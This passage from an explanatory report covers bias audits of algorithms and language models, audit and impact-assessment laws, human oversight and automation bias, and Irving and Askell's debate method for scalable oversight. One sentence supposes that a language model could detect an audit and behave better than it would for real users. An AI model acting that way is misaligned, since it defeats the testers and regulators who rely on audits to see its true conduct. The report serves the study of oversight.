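To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors also helped decide who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if enrolment had been based only on the scores.

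The researchers then trained new versions with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. That figure comes from a test on past data, so it does not measure how many patients later received better care.

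### Recent audits of language models

Since 2025 many researchers have audited large language models in roles such as recruiter, career adviser and doctor. Their results often conflict, partly because the models have changed. Of the thirteen newer models that Gao and colleagues tested, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results were not statistically significant under the stricter threshold for fourteen tests. The researchers think developers' later training methods reversed an earlier bias towards White names, but their evidence for that earlier bias comes from a single model. They stress that favouring Black applicants is also unequal treatment.

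Audit results also depend on the task. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four models to advise equally qualified job candidates on what to negotiate for. Across 80,000 requests, only names and pronouns signalled gender. All four models recommended higher salary targets to men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915.

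Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4-mini appear in both studies. In Gao and colleagues' recruiting test, Llama gave more callbacks to women, while GPT-5.4-mini treated men and women about equally. As advisers, both models told women to ask for less money than men. An auditor who tested only callbacks would have missed the bias against women in GPT-5.4-mini's advice. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) found a similar split. Where models graded men's and women's answers differently, they marked the women's correct more often, but they suggested lower salaries to women.

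Born and colleagues also had the models rank 25 employment terms. The models ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation help higher for men. These differences closely matched the views of 500 American adults about which terms suit a caregiver and which suit a breadwinner. The candidates had said nothing about their families or preferences, though some women may want this advice. The experiment did not measure whether people follow the advice.

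Small changes in wording can alter an audit's result. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) prepared twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate salaries. The models gave the male versions higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82% on average. But the male versions also contained words such as "decisive", and the female versions words such as "empathetic". The researchers gave the male and female versions of 300 résumés the same descriptions. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that played a senior expert. Much of the original gap came from the descriptions.

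*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that language about inclusion in job advertisements led models to favour non-White candidates, while language about cultural fit led models to penalise them. An employer could therefore get biased results from a model that had passed an audit because of the wording of its own advertisements.

Medical audits follow the same design. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds. According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients as for other patients, and advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. The medical facts were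 identical in every version of a case, so clinical need could not explain the differences.

An audit can find a difference between groups without showing which group it hurts. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that Llama 3 responded differently to Black and White users on a little under half of medical questions. Across all the questions, it was more likely to advise Black users to seek medical attention. This could protect Black users better or send them on needless visits, and an auditor needs a medical standard to tell which.

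### What outside audits can miss

An audit can show that a system treats groups differently without showing why. An outsider with only the health-care software's scores and the patients' medical records could have found the racial gap, but Obermeyer and colleagues could explain it only because they knew what the software predicted. The remedy depends on the cause, and deleting race from the data would have achieved nothing because the software already ignored it. Similarly, Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal in callbacks to training, but they cannot confirm this from the callbacks alone.

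Audits also find only the harms that someone thought to test for. Born and colleagues used only names that Americans associate with White people, and Keita and colleagues used only "he" and "she". Most audits of language models vary race and gender, yet Keita and colleagues cite a review of hiring experiments in which discrimination against older and disabled candidates was at least as severe as discrimination against ethnic minorities. An audit based on names would not detect that a chatbot encourages a distressed user's delusions.

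The original experiments worked because employers did not know that anyone was testing them. A language model that receives thousands of nearly identical applications may detect the test, and could then behave better than it would for a real employer.

Audits can also become outdated when developers update their systems. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing Algorithms*, a later review of the field, note that the content auditors study keeps changing. Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, collected 30,618 choices between patients from an OpenAI model on 8 October 2025 and published their paper on 28 August 2026. They accessed the model under the name "gpt-5-chat-latest", which OpenAI can reassign to a newer version. A hospital using that name on the publication date might have received a model they had never tested.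 Researchers can repeat their questions after an update, as Raji and Buolamwini did with the same faces, but if the developer has withdrawn the old version, nobody can recheck the original result.

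## Laws that require audits and impact assessments

Outside researchers could explain the bias in the health-care algorithm only because a hospital opened its records to them. Few organisations do this voluntarily, so some governments have turned the researchers' methods into legal duties. Since 2019, Canada has required federal departments to write an impact assessment before they use a system, and New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023. The European Union and Colorado passed broader laws in 2024 but later postponed the laws' main requirements.

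### From environmental law to algorithms

Impact assessments come from environmental law. Since 1970 the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to write a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. An agency planning a motorway must describe the likely damage and consider alternatives. Opponents can sue if the statement is inadequate, and a judge can halt the project until the agency corrects it. But the Supreme Court held in 1989 that the act allows unwise decisions as long as they are informed, so an agency that has honestly described the damage may still go ahead with the project.

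*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), written for the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, proposed a similar procedure for public agencies that use software to make decisions about people. An agency would review a system before acquiring it, disclose it to the public and invite comments. The agency would have to renew the assessment periodically, and people could challenge the agency if it had hidden a system or ignored a serious problem.

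Three years later, in *Assembling Accountability*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Moss, Watkins and colleagues asked what makes such an assessment more than a form to fill in. They treated accountability as a relationship in which an organisation must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court or regulator, that can question it and impose consequences. They identified ten components common to all existing kinds of impact assessment, including the event that triggers the assessment, the people who carry it out, the public's access to it and the redress available to anyone harmed.

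The study also distinguishes the impacts that assessors measure from the harms people suffer. An assessment of hiring software might compare rejections by race and find no difference, yet miss the harm to a disabled applicant who could not finish a timed video interview.

### Canada's scoring system

Canada's Treasury Board sets administrative rules for federal departments. Its Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the results before it puts an automated decision system into production. The department must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

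The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department has taken to reduce that risk. The risk questions include the type of decision, the data and the design of the algorithm. Points for the risk answers add up to a raw impact score. If the mitigation answers earn at least 80% of the points available, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. The final score, as a share of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels applies.

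| Level | Score | Expected effects | Outside expert review | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none | None | Software may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible | At least one expert | Software may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | At least one expert | A person must decide |
| IV | Over 75% | Very high, irreversible | At least two experts | A person must decide, and the Treasury Board must approve the system |

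Higher levels also bring stricter duties to notify the public, explain refusals and train staff.

Suppose a department wants software to assess claims for a disability benefit. Many claimants are ill or poor, someone wrongly refused could lose their home, and the software uses medical data. The raw score is 56%, which is level III, so a person must make each final decision. The department then reports that it has tested the software for bias, consulted disability groups and set up an appeals process. These answers earn more than 80% of the mitigation points, and the resulting deduction lowers the score to about 48%, which is level II and allows the software to refuse a claim with no person involved.

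That may be reasonable if the tests and appeals work well. But the department filled in the questionnaire itself and has a reason to prefer the lower level. The main check is the outside expert, whom the department selects and contacts under a Government of Canada (2025) guide.

There is little evidence about compliance. In 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, published a register of about 300 automated tools that Canadian government bodies had used or tried. Departments had published fewer than 20 assessments by then, so the public could read an assessment for only a small fraction of the government's tools. These figures do not give a compliance rate, because the directive covers only systems that help make administrative decisions and exempts those that predate April 2020.

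Officials have revised the process several times, and the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, describes changes to both the questions and the scoring. It also reports that the employment and transport departments and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police have all used the process. GCcollab's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a draft that the government circulated for consultation, listed problems with the directive's scope, peer review and the timing of publication. The directive originally covered only services to the public, but the Treasury Board extended it in 2023 to internal uses such as hiring civil servants.

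### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits and applies to private companies. The city council passed it in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after delaying the start twice. The law covers automated employment decision tools, which are programs that score, rank or classify people for hiring or promotion.

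An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must post a summary on its website and tell candidates in advance that it will use the tool. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could post an audit showing that its software selects women half as often as men and still comply, though it might be breaking federal discrimination law. The city expected that publishing the results would lead applicants to avoid employers with bad results and employers to look for fairer software.

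In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find this information. In the autumn of 2023, 155 trained students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers about anything the students had missed. They confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

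The researchers could not show that any missing audit broke the law, although these numbers look like widespread noncompliance. The city's rules cover a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. That means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that companies decide for themselves whether they meet this definition, so two employers can use identical software and only the one that says it gives the score the most weight needs an audit.

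Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation. The employer may not use a covered tool, may not know about the law, may have decided it does not apply, or may be hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

### Why an employer might hide an audit

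Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below the 0.8 threshold set by the 80% rule. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below it, and some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues found that one employer had removed a report with two low ratios, although the employer may have stopped using the software in New York.

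The incentives make this kind of selection plausible. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, but few employers expected to pay it. A low ratio posted on a company's website can help rejected applicants sue under federal law. Private lawsuits remain possible even though President Trump told federal agencies in 2025 to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes without proof of intent. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise an employer with a bad result not to post it, even though withholding it would break the city's law.

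### The contents of the published audits

A larger study found more low ratios. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted here if even one is low.

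Gerchick and colleagues also found that many audits revealed little about real hiring. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes almost no data on its own applicants. The law also allows test data when there are too few real records. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in some cases the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will usually show little difference between groups, even if the real tool favors one group.

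Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, often because they had not stated it. Auditors left these people out of the calculation. Suppose the software selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and *x* more applicants are of unknown background. If all of them belonged to that group, its true selection rate would lie in the range

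*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

Suppose the software selected 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black and half of the White applicants, the group with the highest selection rate. The reported impact ratio is 0.90. If the race of another 25 applicants is unknown, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 36% to 56% and the ratio from 0.72 to 1.12, so the audit cannot rule out a failure.

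Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is close to a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones.

Some of these weaknesses come from the rules themselves. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city left auditors to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also let auditors omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so the audits often give no figures for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders.

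### Enforcement by complaint

New York City relied on complaints to find violations, although rejected applicants often do not know software was involved. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's summary of a state audit, reports two complaints in two years.

The office of New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published that state audit in December 2025, covering July 2023 to June 2025. The audit concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The staff also made 12 test calls to the city's general helpline, which sent 75% of them to the wrong place, according to N'dure's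 *NYC Local Law 144*.

Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Their firm sells these bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement. But WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) independently reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff, and warns businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement of the laws the department administers.

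Even without enforcement, the law changed some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some companies had stopped using the tools, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it used them for jobs everywhere except New York. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the recruiters who replaced the software may also discriminate, and no law requires an audit of their decisions.

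### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and classes others as high-risk, including many in employment, credit, education and policing. Article 27 requires certain organisations to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance.

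The assessment must describe how and for how long the organisation will use the system, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harm they might suffer. It must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The organisation sends the results to a national regulator. Public authorities must also put a summary in an EU database, but the Act does not require anyone to publish the full assessment. An ordinary private employer does not have to write an assessment, even though its hiring software counts as high-risk and must meet the Act's other requirements.

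These duties will arrive more than six years after the first proposal:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final text |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models apply |
| June 2026 | The EU approves a postponement of the high-risk rules |
| August 2026 | Most other rules apply |
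| December 2026 | Further bans, added in 2026, apply |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring apply (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply (originally August 2027) |

One reason for the postponement was a shortage of technical standards. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Without one, it must work out for itself what the law's general phrases require. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, traces the delay. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to produce the high-risk standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

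The Council, which represents national governments, gave the postponement its final approval in late June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU only bought itself time, because the changes left those demands largely in place. People who think the Act demands too little object instead that applicants must wait another sixteen months for protections that legislators had already agreed on.

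### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a law in May 2024 on AI that helps make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. It required organisations using these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and, in most cases, to complete an impact assessment every year. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to the end of June.

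Colorado's AI Act never took effect. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block it, and the state suspended enforcement, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026). Colorado repealed and replaced the law on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law is due to start on 1 January 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) describes it as narrower than the original in *A view from DC*.

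In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to wait at least twelve months after publishing its final rules before enforcing them. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, which Crenshaw considered too vague to plan around. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked the state for stronger rules.

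### Paperwork and accountability

Critics of these laws worry that organisations will produce documents instead of making their systems safer. Employment law offers a precedent. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that American employers responded to civil rights laws by creating anti-discrimination policies and grievance offices. Judges came to accept these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

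Something similar could happen with AI. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins and colleagues, 2021) describes Canada's assessment as "checklist-style", and a department can complete a checklist without learning much about how its software affects people. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues found an audit that relied entirely on test data and gave every result a green mark. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. An employer can show such an audit to a worried applicant or a judge, and the software may look safer than it would with no audit.

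Defenders reply that other people can contest a document once it is public. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the random scores only because the law required employers to publish their audits. Despite their criticisms, Wright and colleagues think Local Law 144 is most likely to help by making employers measure their results and discuss whether they need the software. A written forecast also makes it harder for an organisation to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

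The case for requiring an assessment is convincing only where someone can act on the document. Environmental groups can challenge a poor impact statement in court, and the threat of delay gives agencies a reason to do the work properly. Local Law 144 gives applicants no right to sue, and complaints go to a department that has struggled to recognise violations. In the EU, a regulator will receive the rights assessments, but outsiders will see only summaries of the ones public authorities carry out, which will make it hard to spot a weak one.

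Several of these faults have simple remedies. Wright and colleagues want the law to cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer claims to give it. Both research teams want a central public collection of audits in a standard format, so that missing or altered reports are easier to notice.

The auditors' incentives may need to change too, because New York employers choose and pay their own auditors. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution, and the auditors often reported false readings. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran a randomised trial in which some factories instead received a randomly assigned auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that other inspectors might recheck the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories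 they audited cut their pollution.

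## Human oversight of AI decisions

Even an honest auditor tests a system only on certain cases and at certain times. Many governments, including Canada's, therefore also require human oversight, in which a person can check, correct or stop an AI system's decisions. These rules depend on people noticing when the software is wrong, and researchers have tested many times whether they do.

### Forms of oversight

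Oversight takes three main forms:

- A person approves each decision. For instance, a caseworker reads the software's recommendation on a benefit claim and accepts or rejects it before it takes effect.
- A person monitors the system and can intervene. An engineer might watch what an AI agent is doing and shut it down if necessary.
- A person reviews decisions afterwards. An official might re-examine a refused claim because the claimant appealed, or check a sample of past decisions.

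Approval is slow, so an office with a backlog has a reason to accept whatever the software recommends. Monitoring can fail because people struggle to supervise an agent that works faster than they can follow or on subjects they do not know, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out. Appeals come after the harm, and Green (2021) notes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that many people lack the means or knowledge to appeal.

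Reviewing many decisions together can reveal faults that nobody could see in a single case. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a model that hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers who checked its record over 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw one alert at a time, so they could not judge its overall accuracy.

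### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated system's output and disregard evidence against it. It produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as when a recruiter rejects a good applicant because the software ranked her low. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm.

Sánchez reviews an experiment on commission errors in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible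 to bad advice, but it does not measure how often bad advice misleads them at work, because real products make far fewer mistakes and no patient's health depended on the answers.

Omission errors can be just as serious. In a smaller experiment, ten British screening specialists read 60 mammogram examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them.

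Experience protects some people from AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for weak spots in blood vessels. When the AI raised false alarms, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%, while very experienced readers did not change their ratings. Even doctors who read a scan correctly can follow the AI's mistaken estimate when they choose a treatment. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors did this in 19.4% of the breast scan cases they had classified correctly.

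Training does not fully solve the problem either. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received ordinary advice. The trial included no untrained doctors, so the course may have helped somewhat. In another experiment, the same wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. So part of the problem is that people find it hard to judge any advice when they are unsure of the answer themselves.

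### Green's case against oversight rules

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by software, fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". An agency can satisfy the first kind of rule by having someone approve every recommendation without reading it. The stricter rules require people to understand the software, disagree with it when it is wrong, and weigh other information properly. Green argues that most of the evidence shows people cannot do this reliably.

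People who oversee algorithms make mistakes both by trusting them too much and by overriding them. Police in London believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score. Green also draws on an older argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that organisations automate a task because a machine does it better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch the machine's errors.

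Green's second argument is that oversight rules can make a flawed system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew about the program's possible errors and biases but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the COMPAS score. Green finds this circular because there is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the judge's discretion is weak protection against its errors.

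Oversight can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the software's suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

Green wants agencies to explain in writing why an algorithm suits a decision and to give evidence that the planned human oversight works. This resembles an impact assessment, except that the agency could use the algorithm only after a public review and approval.

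The strength of Green's argument depends on what an agency would do without an oversight rule. If it would use the software anyway, even a weak human check may prevent some harm. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The rule does damage when a court or legislature accepts software only because it was promised human oversight, and the Wisconsin case fits that description well.

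### Evidence on human and AI teams

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine results from different kinds of test, the paper used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average results divided by the typical spread of individual results.

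Teams of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Teams did better than people alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
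| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosing patients from written cases | 74% | 92% | 76% |

The bird and hotel figures are accuracy rates from one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. The diagnosis figures are median scores from a randomised trial of 50 doctors, which Sánchez reviews. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored about the same as those who could not, although GPT-4 alone scored much higher than either group.

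This pattern is a problem for oversight because organisations often adopt AI for tasks that it does better than their staff. As AI improves, it will outperform staff on more tasks, so this safeguard can weaken even if the rules stay the same. However, an overseer who slightly lowers a system's average accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent a rare disaster or can explain a decision to the person it affects.

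### Explanations and over-reliance

Several of the policies Green examined recommend that software explain its decisions so that people can check them. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea with 1,626 people, who judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive or answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so each had a chance to correct the other.

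Human-AI teams outperformed both people and AI alone, but explanations gave no significant benefit beyond showing how confident the AI was. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the losses when it was wrong nearly cancelled out the gains when it was right.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with chatbots in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a chatbot's answers, some of them wrong. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, as did explanations that contradicted themselves. A link lets the reader check a claim against something other than the chatbot's own argument.

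Explanations may work better when people can learn from their mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the papers that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. Explanations were associated with better team results in experiments where participants learned whether they had been right, and with worse results where they did not. The two groups of experiments also differed in other ways, so the feedback may not be the cause. Many real overseers get little feedback. For example, an employer rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed.

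### The Swedish mammography trial

People and AI worked well together in a trial of breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

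In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* explains that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a negative result. An earlier analysis of the trial, which Sánchez summarises, found that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

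The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that doctors diagnose before the next screening is due or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so chance could explain the difference, although Live Science reported that AI had reduced these cancers. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and the result met that standard.

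The researchers did not measure deaths from breast cancer or include a group in which the software worked alone. The trial therefore shows that radiologists did better with AI than without it, but not how well they corrected the software's mistakes.

### Why some arrangements work

The experiment with planted errors also used mammograms, so the medical task cannot explain why the Swedish trial went better. One difference is that nearly a third of the suggestions in that experiment's main test were wrong. Another may be how easily people could check the AI's output. In the Swedish trial, the software marked part of an image for the radiologist to look at. GPT-4 gave doctors conclusions in fluent prose, and checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez offers this as a hypothesis, since the trials did not test it.

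The Swedish trial also reorganised the work by reserving the second reading for the mammograms most likely to show cancer, instead of having two radiologists read every one. Few researchers have studied such a division of labour. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. In those experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone, by 0.22 on average, but the gain could be due to chance.

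Another option is to keep the person's judgement independent. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Specialists discussed any mammogram to which the AI gave a high risk score, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI could therefore add suspicious cases, but its result could not lead a radiologist to leave one unflagged. Green likewise cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm's advice after making a preliminary decision.

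Even good human oversight may deteriorate if people lose skills they no longer practise. Sánchez reports on 19 experienced doctors in Poland who checked patients for bowel growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, they found such growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison over six months, so a change in the patients could also explain the fall.

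### Irving and Askell's call for social scientists

Developers also rely on human judgement to train AI, and people cannot reliably rate answers that they do not understand. Researchers call the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors "scalable oversight". Irving and Askell, who worked at OpenAI, argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that solving it required experiments on people. An AI system that uses people's answers to learn what they want also learns from their biases and gaps in knowledge. Most safety researchers were trained in machine learning, which had not prepared them to study these problems, so Irving and Askell asked psychologists, economists, political scientists and others to help.

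They illustrated the need with a training method called debate:

1. Two AI systems give different answers to a question.
2. They take turns defending their own answer and attacking the other.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner, so over many debates both systems learn which arguments persuade the judge.

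Suppose someone asks two AI systems where to go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska system objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali system replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the Alaska system has no good reply, Bali wins. The judge can follow this exchange even if they didn't already know about the passport problem.

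Irving and Askell's central hypothesis was that giving true and useful answers is the best strategy in this game. An honest debater can keep questioning a lie until the dispute comes down to something the judge can check. They tried this by having two people look at a photograph of a cat or dog and argue about which it was. The judge could not see the photograph, but each debater could reveal a single pixel. The honest debater usually won. Irving and Askell gave this result little weight, partly because a judge could expose a human liar by demanding many details quickly, which might not work against an AI.

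The hypothesis also depends on the judge. Debate should improve the decisions of a judge who abandons a prejudice when someone points it out, but if the judge welcomes arguments that flatter the prejudice, training will reward the AI for making them. Irving and Askell therefore suspected that debate works only with judges above some threshold of ability. They did not know whether most people would meet it, and said it might vary by question. They hoped that selection and training could produce "superjudges", much as earlier research had identified unusually good forecasters.

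AI systems in 2019 could not debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed using people instead. Two experts would debate a question in their field, one of them lying, before a judge who did not know the answer. In an informal trial on theoretical computer science, the judge misunderstood the question, the honest expert never noticed, and the judge believed the liar. In a second debate, on a different question, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest expert. One drawback of using people is that experts may be poor liars, which would make it too easy for the honest expert to win.

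### Debate experiments since 2019

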